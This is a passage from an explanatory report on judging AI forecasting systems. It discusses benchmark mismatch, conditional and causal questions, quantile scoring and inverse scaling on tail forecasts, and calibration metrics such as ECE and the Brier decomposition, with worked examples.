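| If the government changes, will the new one drop the rule? | 2 years, yes or no | A few precedents | Official withdrawal, but only if the government changes | Pairs of questions in ForecastBench's original design |
| Would a formal objection from us delay the rule? | 2 years, size of an effect | Earlier objections | Nothing directly, because the company either objects or doesn't | Simulated worlds |
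| Which proposals should we be following? | Open | Trade press, the company's own contacts | Hindsight | None |

Only the question about the draft has many close counterparts in the benchmark. The company should also write down roughly how much money depends on each answer, because the question about the fee might matter more than the other four combined.

### Subjects

When Karger and colleagues introduced ForecastBench, they tabulated the 6,402 questions in its bank by source and subject. Paleka and colleagues reprinted the table to show how uneven the mix was.

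| Source | Questions | Largest subject |
|---|---|---|
| ACLED, a database of armed conflict and protests | 3,220 | Security and defence (all) |
| Polymarket | 914 | Sport (468) |
| Metaculus | 722 | Science and technology (172) |
| Yahoo Finance | 509 | Economics and business (all) |
| Wikipedia | 428 | Health and biology (215) |
| Manifold | 372 | Miscellaneous (151) |
| Three smaller sources | 237 | Economics and business (168) |

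Half of the bank comes from a single conflict database. Those questions follow a few templates, and Paleka and colleagues consider answering them closer to extending a time series than to judging a one-off event. Politics and governance, the packaging company's subject, has 335 questions, or 5% of the bank. The score weights questions differently, with market questions counting for half, so conflict questions do not make up half of a model's result.

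The market platforms as a group lean towards American politics, business and sport. Polymarket's users favour cryptocurrency prices and sport, and many Manifold questions are personal ("Will I go to the gym today?"). Good Judgment notes that some market questions are really data-series questions, such as those about casualties in a war or the price of a commodity on a given date. A buyer therefore can't assume that the market score reflects judgment about politics, and needs to read a sample of the questions to check.

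### Long horizons and numerical answers

The ForecastBench questions with known outcomes lean towards the shortest horizons, as Good Judgment pointed out in April. This matters a great deal to the packaging company because regulation moves slowly, and a forecaster can build a good short-term record by assuming that nothing will change. Suppose a rule has a 4% chance of adoption in any given month. A forecaster who always answers 0% would get an average Brier score of 0.04 on one-month questions, which looks excellent. But the chance of adoption within two years is 1 − 0.96²⁴, or about 62%, so the same forecaster would average about 0.62 on two-year questions.

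Waiting for the longer forecasts to resolve helps only partly, because a live score on two-year forecasts always describes a model at least two years old.

Simulations allow long-range forecasts to be scored without waiting for real events. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) used Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which computer-controlled civilizations build cities, trade and fight. Each model received a written report on a game at turn 60 and answered questions about later turns. Across nine models, the average Brier score on yes-or-no questions rose from 0.205 at 30 turns ahead to 0.264 at 210 turns, which is worse than the 0.25 a model would get by always answering 50%. On numerical questions, such as how many cities a civilization would have, the models gave a range of values, and their error was 4.8 times as large at 210 turns as at 30.

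The ranking also depended on the form of the answer. Of the nine models, GPT-5.1 did best on yes-or-no questions, and o3, an older OpenAI model, did best on numerical ones. So FutureEval's results on numerical questions are more useful for the company's fee question than any ForecastBench score.

There is some evidence about forecasts over several years, though it covers people and not AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast long-term risks. The follow-up report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, covers 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025 and finds the two groups about equally accurate overall. The superforecasters had earned their title mostly on questions that resolved sooner, and that record gave them no clear advantage here. They may still have forecast well, since they matched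 experts who knew the subjects better.

### Conditional and causal questions

The packaging company wants to know what a new government would do with the rule. This is a conditional question, which asks how likely one event is if another happens. In the Forecasting Research Institute's test about a year ago, the AI systems that did worse on such questions seemed not to fully understand the concept. The institute is preparing a new test.

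A common mistake is to give the chance of both events when asked for a conditional probability. Suppose the government has a 30% chance of changing, and a new government would have a 60% chance of dropping the rule. The chance of both is 18%, but the correct answer to the conditional question is 60%. The company can check for this mistake by asking the model separately for the chance of a change, the chance of both events, and the conditional probability. The first multiplied by the third should equal the second.

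For *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026), Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, asked experts and two commercial AI forecasters to assume that an event had happened and estimate what would follow. One such event was the Justice Department announcing an investigation of a leading opposition politician. The group warns that people and AI systems may both have failed at times to assume the event. FutureSearch, one of the AI forecasters, explicitly made this mistake in its written reasons for one forecast.

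Conditional questions are also slow to yield scores. With a 30% condition, seven out of ten questions will, on average, never count.

Even a correct conditional probability isn't enough for the company to decide whether to object to the rule. Suppose regulators have issued 100 similar rules, of which 50 were controversial. Companies objected to 40 of the controversial rules and 10 of the others. Regulators delayed 60% of the controversial rules and 20% of the others, whether or not anyone objected. Of the 50 rules that companies objected to, 26 were delayed (24 controversial, 2 not), which is 52%. Of the other 50, 14 were delayed (6 controversial, 8 not), which is 28%. A forecaster who reported 52% and 28% would be accurate, but objecting had no effect on delays. The 24-point gap exists because companies objected more often to controversial rules, which were more likely to be delayed. A manager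 given only the two forecasts might mistake that gap for the effect of objecting.

Statisticians write the conditional probability as P(Y | X) and the causal one as P(Y | do(X)), where "do" means that someone intervenes to bring X about. FutureSearch offers separate functions for the two, and its *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* directs anyone who controls the condition, such as a manager choosing a supplier, to the causal one. The distinction is correct, but the documentation is not evidence that the causal forecasts are accurate.

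Such evidence is hard to get because only one version of history happens. In a game, researchers can copy a saved position, change one thing and play both versions. Lee and colleagues tried this with two changes, switching a civilization's government and adding 500 gold to its treasury. All nine models forecast the altered game somewhat better when told about the change, but the researchers call these trials demonstrations.

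*CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test in the same game, with eleven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The models predicted quantities such as wealth and military strength with and without each of 11 kinds of change. A model's score is 1 minus the ratio of its total error in predicting the effects to the total size of the real effects, so a model that always predicts no effect scores 0. If a change really adds 10 units and a model predicts 25, the error is 15 and the score is 1 − 15/10 = −0.5.

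In the main setting, all eleven models scored below zero, and nine scored below −0.3. Opus 5 scored highest, at −0.08. Most models guessed the direction of the effect better than chance, but they tended to overreact and shifted their forecasts about as much for dummy changes, which had little or no effect, as for real ones. Chance events in the game limit the best achievable score to about 0.39, but they don't explain the negative scores, since a model could always have predicted no change. GLM-5.3 was the best of the eleven at plain numerical forecasting but was worse than GPT-5.6 Sol at predicting which way a change would push the results.

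GPT-5.6 Sol's score for predicted effects rose from −0.60 to 0.13 when it had tools and a manual of the game's rules and regularities. Good background material on how a regulator works might similarly help the packaging company, although a regulator has no complete rulebook.

Outside games, researchers can estimate what would have happened without a policy and compare that with what happened. *No Note Is an Island* (2026) did this for five policy changes affecting Weibo Annotations, a fact-checking feature on the Chinese social network. The researchers fitted a statistical model to the data from before each change, projected it forward, and counted an increase or decrease when the actual outcome differed from the projection by more than 20%. Language models and 12 people familiar with the feature then answered 40 questions using only the earlier data. The packaging company could test a model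 this way on past rules. But the correct answers are estimates, and 40 questions about five events contain far less information than 40 independent questions.

### Deciding what to ask

No leaderboard covers the company's last question, which proposals to follow. Good Judgment, which sells question writing, says that in its trials AI systems wrote questions that relied on nonexistent data, had ambiguous criteria, or missed the political context that would make the answer useful. It gives no figures. Research systems can now write clear questions in bulk, but a clear question can still be useless to a decision-maker.

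The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to measure how useful forecasting questions are. Between 2022 and 2023, it interviewed experts to find questions about events by 2030 whose answers would change their minds about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much they would learn about the long-term risk from the answer to each question. The average question from the interviews was nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms (p = 0.025). The sample is tiny and the measure relies on the superforecasters' own conditional forecasts, but the difference suggests that popular questions, which supply much of the benchmarks' material, can leave out what a decision-maker needs to know.

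### Whether the skill transfers

These mismatches would matter less if forecasting were largely one skill. Any forecaster has to find evidence, work out how often similar things happen, and adjust for what is different this time. A model that does this well for elections might also do it well for packaging rules.

Li and colleagues offer some support. They combined each model's results from the game into one score and compared it with the model's scores on ForecastBench, FutureEval and Prophet Arena, another live benchmark. The correlations ranged from 0.79 to 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect match, but each comparison covered only four to six models. When they pooled the comparisons, the correlation was 0.73, about the same as the game score's correlation with an index of general ability (0.76). Lee and colleagues compared 30 models and found correlations of 0.43 with ForecastBench's dataset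 questions and 0.48 with a general index. More capable models tend to be better at both kinds of forecasting, so a buyer might learn as much from a model's general ability as from its forecasting score.

Bright Line Watch's comparison is closer to the packaging company's situation, because it concerns government actions up to two and a half years away. The group compared Metaculus users' forecasts with those of three AI forecasters, Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch, on 38 questions about threats to American democracy in 2027–2028. The correlation between the Metaculus forecast and the median AI forecast was 0.88 overall and 0.65 for the events that had not already happened in 2025–2026. Even with correlations like these, the forecasts can differ widely on single questions.

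| Will this happen in 2027–2028? | Metaculus | Mantic | Preseen | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The president's net worth reaches four times its earlier value | 66% | 19% | 31% | 14% |
| Congress passes new limits on voting | 51% | 43% | 26% | 27% |
| The executive tells federal police not to enforce a court order | 45% | 11% | 15% | 17% |
| Two or more losing candidates in competitive races refuse to concede | 27% | 48% | 23% | 55% |

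The outcomes won't be known until the end of 2028, so the comparison measures agreement, not accuracy. According to Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), Mantic's forecasts date from June 16, eight weeks before the Metaculus figures. Metaculus also publishes its forecasts, so the AI systems may have read them.

For events in 2025–2026, the correlation was only 0.30, and many of the disagreements were about whether something had already happened. Preseen and FutureSearch noticed that a retired vice admiral's campaign for Congress met the criteria of one question, which Metaculus users gave a 7% chance of resolving as Yes. They also noticed that a government contract probably met the criteria of another. Metaculus later resolved both as Yes. On other questions, the AI systems seem to have read too much into the evidence. Preseen gave a 98% chance, and FutureSearch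 61%, to the repeal of a state law protecting people from lawsuits over public statements. Metaculus users gave it 3%, and Bright Line Watch did not find the evidence strong enough to recommend resolving the question. A company that tracks regulation could benefit from the systems' thorough searches but would need someone to check their interpretation of the law.

Predictions of scientific results can be scored immediately. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had AI models propose 288 changes to machine-learning programs, half meant to help and half to harm, and then ran the changed programs. Five current models predicted the effect of each change from its description and code. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, predicted the direction of the effect correctly 82% of the time, and its predictions accounted for about half of the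 variation in results (R² = 0.49). R² was 0.38 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.13 for Kimi K3, the weakest.

Success on one task was weak evidence of success on another. Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 for a program that detects abusive comments and 0.39 for one that identifies dog breeds, while GPT-6 Astra ranged from 0.81 to 0.02. Results varied this much even though all eight tasks came from the same kind of programming contest, so the packaging company has little reason to expect an average over elections and sport to predict accuracy on the company's own subject.

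Bansal and colleagues also conclude that the models underestimate large effects. When a change improved a result by 2 units, Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2 on average. But a user starts with the prediction and wants to estimate the result. Dividing R² by the slope of the researchers' fitted line (0.49/0.61) shows that the real improvement averages about 0.8 units for every unit Opus 5.5 predicts. For the other four models, it averages between 0.6 and 0.7. Users should therefore scale these predictions down, even though the largest real effects exceeded what the models predicted.

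### Reweighting the scores

If a benchmark has the right types of question in the wrong proportions, a buyer can correct for this by averaging the scores within each type, then weighting each average by that type's share of the buyer's own questions. ForecastBench publishes its forecasts, so buyers can do this calculation. Suppose the packaging company compares two imaginary models on the same 500 questions.

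| Question type | Share of benchmark | Share at the company | Model A's Brier score | Model B's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data series | 50% | 10% | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Sport | 30% | 0% | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Politics and regulation | 20% | 90% | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Average with benchmark's shares | | | 0.158 | 0.178 |
| Average with company's shares | | | 0.183 | 0.152 |

Model A leads on the benchmark, but model B suits the company better. The second average for B is 0.1 × 0.17 + 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.152. The company could weight the average by shares of money at stake instead of shares of questions.

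The correction makes the result less certain because nearly all the weight now falls on the 100 political questions. If errors vary as much in one type of question as in another and the questions are independent, the margin of error roughly doubles, as if the company had tested the models on 123 questions instead of 500. Splitting the questions further, by country or by horizon, would leave even fewer in each group.

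Reweighting can correct for differences in subject, horizon and answer type (yes-or-no or numerical), as long as the benchmark has enough scored questions of each kind and in each combination the buyer needs. For example, a benchmark with one-month questions about regulation and two-year questions about conflict has no two-year questions about regulation. Anyone who estimates accuracy on those from the other questions is assuming that a longer horizon makes both subjects harder by the same amount. Numerical answers also need their own score, which the buyer shouldn't average with Brier scores.

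Reweighting a benchmark's questions can't make up for a type of question it lacks. Suppose 40% of the company's questions are conditional and the benchmark has none. If model B averages 0.152 on the other 60%, those contribute 0.091 to its overall score. The conditional questions could add anything from 0 to 0.4, so the overall score could be between 0.09 and 0.49. The benchmark therefore can't show whether the model would do better for this company than always forecasting 50%. The same is true of causal questions, choosing what to ask, and questions that depend on the company's private information, which no public benchmark includes.

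## Scoring forecasts of extreme outcomes

Some users need to know how large an outcome could be, not only whether it will pass a given level. For example, a hospital preparing for a measles outbreak must decide how many beds to set aside. Suppose a model gives an 85% chance of more than 50 cases, and 100 people fall ill. The forecast's Brier score is 0.0225, which is excellent. The score would be the same whether the model's bad-case estimate was 1,000 cases or 10,000, although the hospital would prepare very differently for each.

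### Quantile forecasts and their scores

In a quantile forecast, the forecaster gives several numbers, each with a stated chance that the outcome will not exceed it. In a forecast of case counts, for example, a 90th percentile of 1,000 means the forecaster gives a 90% chance of at most 1,000 cases.

The pinball loss scores each forecast percentile. Let q be the forecast, τ its level (0.9 for the 90th percentile) and y the outcome. The loss is τ(y − q) if the outcome is above the forecast and (1 − τ)(q − y) if it is below. A lower loss is better. If the outcome is 100, a 90th percentile of 10,000 has a loss of 0.1 × 9,900 = 990, and one of 1,000 has a loss of 0.1 × 900 = 90.

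The uneven weights make the scoring rule proper, meaning that forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting what they believe. Raising a 90th-percentile forecast by one case adds 0.1 to the penalty if the outcome is below the forecast and subtracts 0.9 if it is above. These changes balance when the outcome is nine times as likely to fall below the forecast as above it, as it should be for a 90th percentile.

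Here are two complete forecasts for the hospital, with their losses when the outcome is 100.

| Percentile | Forecast A | Loss | Forecast B | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 40 | 6 | 40 | 6 |
| 25th | 70 | 7.5 | 70 | 7.5 |
| 50th | 120 | 10 | 120 | 10 |
| 75th | 300 | 50 | 300 | 50 |
| 90th | 1,000 | 90 | 10,000 | 990 |
| Average | | 32.7 | | 212.7 |

If we draw a straight line between the 10th and 25th percentiles, both forecasts imply an 85% chance of more than 50 cases. With 8,000 cases, A's 90th percentile would have a loss of 6,300 and B's only 200, but a single outcome can't show which forecast was better.

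The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) covers the whole range of outcomes:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome y will be at most z, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if y is at most z and 0 otherwise. The squared term is the Brier score for a yes-or-no question with threshold z, so the CRPS adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold. It has the same units as the outcome, and lower is better. *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) gives a standard approximation, twice the average pinball loss. This approximation is about 65 cases for A and 425 for B.

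B's error is spread across thousands of thresholds. At a threshold of 5,000, B gives an 18% chance of more cases, and its Brier score is only 0.03, but the CRPS adds up the Brier scores at all the thresholds.

### When more capable models forecast worse

In *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), Merrill, Lee and Karger compared up to 30 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6. They measured general capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and calculated the rank correlation between this index and forecasting accuracy. A negative correlation means that more capable models tend to forecast worse, which researchers call inverse scaling.

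Lee and colleagues first tested models on the strategy games from ForecastBench-Sim. Each model gave five percentiles for quantities such as the gold in a civilization's treasury, and also answered matching yes-or-no questions. Nine models made almost no mistakes when asked about facts already in the game report, so misreading the report doesn't explain the errors in forecasts of later turns.

The correlation between capability and CRPS accuracy was +0.67 at 30 turns ahead and −0.42 at 210 turns. On the yes-or-no questions, the more capable models did better (+0.45). Merrill and colleagues then turned the numerical forecasts into yes-or-no forecasts, using the median outcome as the threshold. For the four quantities that often collapse in the game, the correlation between capability and accuracy was +0.50 under the Brier score and −0.51 under the CRPS, so the scoring rule alone reversed the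 result.

The problem was at the upper end of the forecasts, where the correlation for the 90th percentile fell from +0.78 at the shortest horizon to −0.57 at the longest. The correlation for the 10th percentile stayed near zero. More capable models raised their upper estimates to follow past growth, but some of that growth then stopped. In 91% of the games, a treasury lost more than 40% of its peak value. Capability still seemed to help models forecast the number of technologies, which cannot fall.

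To find the cause, the researchers simulated 50 epidemics in which infections grew exponentially until a public-health intervention reduced transmission. They gave the models 60 days of bare numbers and asked for forecasts up to 210 days ahead. More capable models did worse (−0.62). When the researchers replaced exponential growth with straight-line growth and kept a sudden drop, more capable models did better (+0.61). An appendix contradicts the main text by describing the straight-line result as null, but neither reports a negative result. When the drop was permanent, the result was +0.70.

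A drop alone is therefore not enough to cause the problem. The researchers did not test exponential growth that continues, where a steep extrapolation might well be right. A hospital worried about an uncontrolled outbreak would want results for that case too.

A comparison across companies can't separate the effect of a model's size from the effect of its training. The researchers therefore tested two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, each before and after post-training, the stage in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant. The table gives the median CRPS at 210 days for 100 simulated epidemics and 100 straight-line series without a drop.

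| Version | Epidemics | Straight-line growth |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion, before post-training | 190 | 5.3 |
| 70 billion, after | 230 | 6.4 |
| 405 billion, before | 680 | 5.4 |
| 405 billion, after | 23,000 | 5.4 |

Model size and post-training each increased the error on epidemics, and together they increased it far more. Post-training made the error at least ten times larger in 41% of epidemics for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one. After post-training, the larger model's mean error was about 4 × 10⁵⁴ infections, even though the simulated populations had at most a million people. Meta's post-training combines several steps, and the experiment can't isolate which one is responsible.

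### Real outbreaks, prices and house values

The pattern also appeared in historical data, which the models again saw as unlabelled numbers.

| Series | Forecast horizon | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 cases, 60 countries | 30 to 210 days | −0.54 | −0.78 to −0.19 |
| House prices, 19 US cities, from the end of 2005 | 36 months | −0.67 | −0.82 to −0.40 |
| Consumer prices, 12 hyperinflations | 12 to 48 months | −0.59 | −0.82 to −0.25 |
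| Measles, 1,339 state seasons | 2 weeks | +0.64 | +0.33 to +0.85 |
| Measles, the same seasons | 20 weeks | −0.41 | −0.69 to −0.03 |

The researchers chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation series because growth had reversed in them. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, show that selecting cases by their outcome can be misleading. In their simulation, an ideal forecaster had a mean error of 0.64, and one who always guessed 2.5 too high had a mean error of 2.51. But on the highest 5% of outcomes, the forecaster who guessed too high had the lower error, 1.16 against 1.35. Choosing series in which growth collapsed instead favours forecasters who always guess low.

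The measles data are better evidence because Merrill and colleagues used every state and season from 1928 to 1962 with enough usable data, however severe the outbreak. But each series starts in the rising phase of an outbreak that later subsides. The result also depends partly on three similar Mistral models. Without them, the correlation at 16 weeks shrinks from −0.40 to −0.20 and is no longer significant.

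Influenza did not show the pattern. The correlation was +0.14 on 50 modern series (p = 0.50) and +0.22 on historical epidemics (p = 0.64), though the historical test included only seven models. The researchers attribute this to influenza rising less steeply before it falls. That is plausible, but a health agency facing a new disease would not know in advance how steeply it will rise.

### Rare but enormous errors

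Most of the forecasts were too low. About 90% of outcomes should fall below a calibrated 90th percentile, but on average only 61% did in the longest-range game forecasts and 21% in the 16-week measles forecasts. The more capable models came closer to 90% in both tests.

The more capable models did worse on the CRPS because their overshoots, though less common than their undershoots, could be enormous. On measles, o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and a version of Grok 4.1 each had an average CRPS above 100,000 cases, while the less capable Mistral models averaged about 400. Merrill and colleagues describe overshooting as more common, but that is hard to reconcile with the fact that four out of five measles outcomes exceeded the forecast 90th percentile.

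Their yes-or-no results on measles support the same conclusion. More capable models had better Brier scores at all nine thresholds tested, the highest of which only 10% of outcomes exceeded. Most of the damage must therefore come from levels that real outbreaks hardly ever reach. The researchers recommend either the CRPS or Brier scores at several high thresholds, but their results imply that a tester using Brier scores would need extremely high thresholds to see the problem.

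Bosse and colleagues raise a more general objection to scoring epidemic forecasts in raw case numbers. If there turn out to be 1,000 cases, forecasts of 10,000 and 100 are both wrong by a factor of ten, but the high forecast misses by 9,000 cases and the low one by 900. Taking logarithms of forecasts and outcomes before computing the CRPS makes the two errors equal. When Bosse and colleagues did this with forecasts from the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub, the ranking of the models changed, and failing to predict a downturn counted for less.

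Merrill and colleagues scored forecasts on the raw numbers, so part of the inverse scaling may reflect that choice. Nobody seems to have published a version scored on logarithms. Raw numbers are the right scale for a hospital that pays for every empty bed, but an agency that wants to know how fast a disease is spreading would learn more from logarithms.

### Would labels and more reasoning help?

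Most of the tests outside the games were unlike normal use. The researchers gave the models numbers without saying what they measured, and set reasoning to the lowest available level. A hospital using a model to forecast measles would tell it that the numbers were measles cases.

Labels helped in some cases. Naming the country and start date raised the correlation for COVID-19 from −0.49 to +0.39. (The paper gives slightly different starting values in different places.) Labels raised the correlation for housing by 0.86, making it positive, and for measles by 0.36, but did not change it for hyperinflation. A generic warning that the trend might not continue helped on housing but not on COVID-19 or hyperinflation.

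The improvement on COVID-19 may come from temporal leakage, because these models learned from text written after the pandemic began and the label gave them a country and a date. A hospital using a model to forecast next year's outbreak would not get that benefit. In a test without the country and date, the researchers told the models only that the numbers described a communicable disease. The correlation at 20 weeks went from −0.50 to −0.08, which suggests that knowing the kind of data helps even without those details.

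A model can identify a hyperinflation when asked directly and still forecast prices badly. Four models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 direct questions about such episodes. Claude Opus 4.6, forecasting Brazilian prices from the late 1980s, wrote that a currency reform could stabilise them. But its forecasts followed the trend, and their medians were about seven million times too high.

More reasoning did not remove the problem in the games. Among the 11 models that reasoned by default, the correlation at the longest horizon was −0.56, compared with −0.42 for all models, but with so few models this correlation was not significant (p = 0.073). Merrill and colleagues also reran three leading models on part of the measles data with extended reasoning, and the models' errors at 16 and 20 weeks changed by less than 5%. They have not yet repeated the full set of measles forecasts this way.

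### Evidence from other tests

Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the study, predates Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. No one seems to have replicated the study or published a reply, and the most closely related later evidence is mixed.

*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested how well models forecast the final results of partly finished runs, including some that had stopped improving. For the runs that had stopped improving, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly predicted further gains in 81% of its answers and Claude Opus 5 in 85%, compared with 68% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. But a predicted gain of just over 1% was enough to count, so these percentages don't show whether newer models still make very large errors.

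*Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026) reports that the typical share-price move GPT-5.6 predicted was 0.39 times the size of the real one. This may not be much of a fault, because share prices are so hard to predict that a sensible forecast should be smaller than most actual moves.

*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested 11 models on 1,000 numerical questions from the news, asking for ranges with a 90% chance of containing the answer. The best model's ranges (Gemini 3.1 Pro) contained the answer 79.1% of the time, and most models fell below 65% when the answer was above 100,000. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company. Coverage measures how often a range misses, not by how much, so this is compatible with the measles results, where capable models also came closer to the right coverage.

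FutureEval has numerical questions, and according to *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026), so does FutureX, another live benchmark. Merrill and colleagues therefore go too far in saying that existing benchmarks for language models use only yes-or-no or threshold scores. Still, a buyer who sees only a Brier score cannot tell how large the errors are.

### What to ask of a system meant for tail risks

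A buyer should ask for forecasts at the percentile they plan around and check that the system can produce them. Some statistical forecasting models can't go beyond the 90th percentile. *t0* (2026) explains that such a model returns its 90th percentile when asked for the 99th. A language model that relies on one of these tools could then report that number as the 99th percentile.

The supplier should report the CRPS, how often outcomes exceeded each percentile, and the worst overshoots, because the average score can hide an important difference between systems. *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts* (2026) compares two models whose 90% ranges had almost the same average width. One model's ranges contained 91.7% of British hourly prices in 2025 and the other's contained 82.3%, yet the models' CRPS values did not differ significantly.

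If only outcomes above some level matter, such as more patients than the hospital has beds, the supplier can use a threshold-weighted CRPS. *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025) explains a version that adds up the Brier scores only for thresholds above the chosen level. This score still uses every forecast, including those for quiet seasons, so it doesn't reward exaggeration. *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of extremes using continuous ranked probability score distributions* (2019) questions whether even a weighted score can reliably show which of two forecasters is better at extremes.

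The test series should include growth that continued, growth that reversed, and periods when little happened. Checking a high percentile requires many cases. If outcomes exceed a system's 99th percentile 3% of the time instead of 1%, there is still a 19% chance of seeing no more than one such outcome in 100 independent forecasts, and the system would appear well calibrated. Simulations can supply more cases, although a system that forecasts well in a game may not do so in an epidemic.

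The buyer can also set limits that need no statistics, such as rejecting any forecast of more infections than there are people, so that it never reaches the person ordering beds.

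## Checking calibration and whether it lasts

Forecasts can still be untrustworthy after the impossible ones are discarded. If a freight company reroutes ships when a model puts the chance of a port strike at 30%, strikes need to follow about 30% of such forecasts, next year as well as this year.

### Measuring calibration

To measure calibration, testers sort forecasts into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and compare the average forecast in each bin with the share of those events that happened. Nel (2025) did this in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* for KalshiBench, a benchmark of questions from the prediction market Kalshi. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.5 on 300 questions.

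| Forecasts | Number | Average forecast | Share that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 36 | 5% | 19% |
| 10–20% | 32 | 15% | 19% |
| 20–30% | 42 | 25% | 33% |
| 30–40% | 31 | 36% | 35% |
| 40–50% | 36 | 44% | 33% |
| 50–60% | 34 | 57% | 35% |
| 60–70% | 29 | 64% | 72% |
| 70–80% | 24 | 75% | 54% |
| 80–90% | 16 | 85% | 69% |
| 90–100% | 20 | 95% | 70% |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the last two columns, with each bin counting in proportion to its number of forecasts:

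ECE = Σ (nₖ/N) × |fₖ − oₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of forecasts in bin k, N is the total number of forecasts, fₖ is the average forecast in the bin, and oₖ is the share of the bin's forecast events that happened. The ECE for Opus 4.5 is 0.120, which means the average gap between fₖ and oₖ, weighted by bin size, is 12 percentage points.

Squaring the gaps instead of taking their size gives one of the three parts of the Brier score:

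Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- Reliability = Σ (nₖ/N) × (fₖ − oₖ)²
- Resolution = Σ (nₖ/N) × (oₖ − o)²
- Uncertainty = o(1 − o), where o is the share of all events that happened

Despite its name, reliability measures calibration error, so lower is better. Resolution measures discrimination, and higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the questions.

The formula follows from splitting the average score in each bin into (fₖ − oₖ)² + oₖ(1 − oₖ), as with the expected score of a single forecast earlier. The first term averages to reliability. The second is the variance of the outcomes within the bin. It averages to uncertainty minus resolution, because the total variance (uncertainty) is the variance within bins plus the variance between them (resolution). *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) gives a more formal derivation. Forecasts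 in the same bin usually differ a little, so the parts may not add up exactly to the average score. In *Foresight Arena* (2026), which sorted 350 forecasts per AI agent into ten bins, the discrepancy was about 0.002 at most.

For Opus 4.5, the bins give 0.020 − 0.034 + 0.241 = 0.227, which matches the Brier score Nel reports. Perfectly correcting its calibration would have improved the score only to 0.207. But forecaster B in the earlier ten-question example, who said 60% for every event that happened and 40% for the rest, scored 0.16 entirely because of poor calibration. A correction could have brought that score to zero.

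The ECE can't be negative, so chance differences between forecasts and outcomes push it up. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) finds that this bias is worse for small samples and for well-calibrated models. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an average ECE of about 0.06 with 300 forecasts spread evenly over ten bins, or about 0.10 with 100 forecasts. A supplier's figure of 0.08 is therefore hard to interpret without the number of forecasts and bins.

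### Calibrated but nearly useless

Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals electing a pope from among themselves. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated, because one of the 100 will be elected. But the forecasts would not help a newspaper decide whose biography to prepare.

A second forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the other 95. This forecaster is less well calibrated, because one of the five 10% events (20%) happened and none of the 0.5% events did. Yet the newspaper would need only five biographies. The second forecaster also has a better Brier score (0.0085 against 0.0099, where lower is better), because the gain in resolution is larger than the loss in reliability.

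The uncertainty term is also why Brier scores from different sets of questions are not comparable. Always forecasting the base rate, the share of such events that normally happen, scores 0.25 on events with a 50% chance but 0.0475 on events with a 5% chance. Paleka and colleagues describe a test with 50 questions of each kind. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but learns nothing about the others averages about 0.125. One who learns nothing about the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the others averages about 0.10, which is the better score, although an insurer that cares about rare events would prefer the first forecaster.

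### Two tests of calibration

KalshiBench's 300 questions resolved in October and November 2025, after the stated training cutoffs of the five models. Nel gave the models each question with the rules for settling it, and asked for a yes-or-no answer and the probability of "yes" as a percentage. In the prompt, Nel also told the models to be calibrated and explained what that meant.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | "No" answers | Percentages below 50% |
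|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 0.120 | 191 | 177 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 0.284 | 204 | 42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 0.297 | 228 | 117 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 0.298 | 211 | 70 |
| GPT-5.2 (extra-high reasoning) | 65.3% | 0.395 | 231 | 1 |

Nel concludes that all five models are overconfident, that extended reasoning makes calibration worse, and that only Opus 4.5 does better than forecasting the base rate. The last two columns give reason to doubt the comparison. GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave only one percentage below 50%. It probably often gave its confidence in its own answer instead of the chance of "yes". In those cases, the scoring would have treated 95% confidence in "no" as a 95% forecast of "yes". Three of the other models show the same mismatch to a lesser degree.

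If GPT-5.2's percentages do describe its confidence in its own answers, it was still overconfident. Its average confidence was 80.1% and its accuracy was 65.3%, a gap of 15 points instead of 40. Nel also found that between 15% and 32% of answers with more than 90% confidence were wrong, depending on the model. So the evidence for overconfidence is fairly good, but the evidence that reasoning harms calibration is weak. A company that connects a model to its own software could easily make the same mistake, and should check that the answers and percentages agree.

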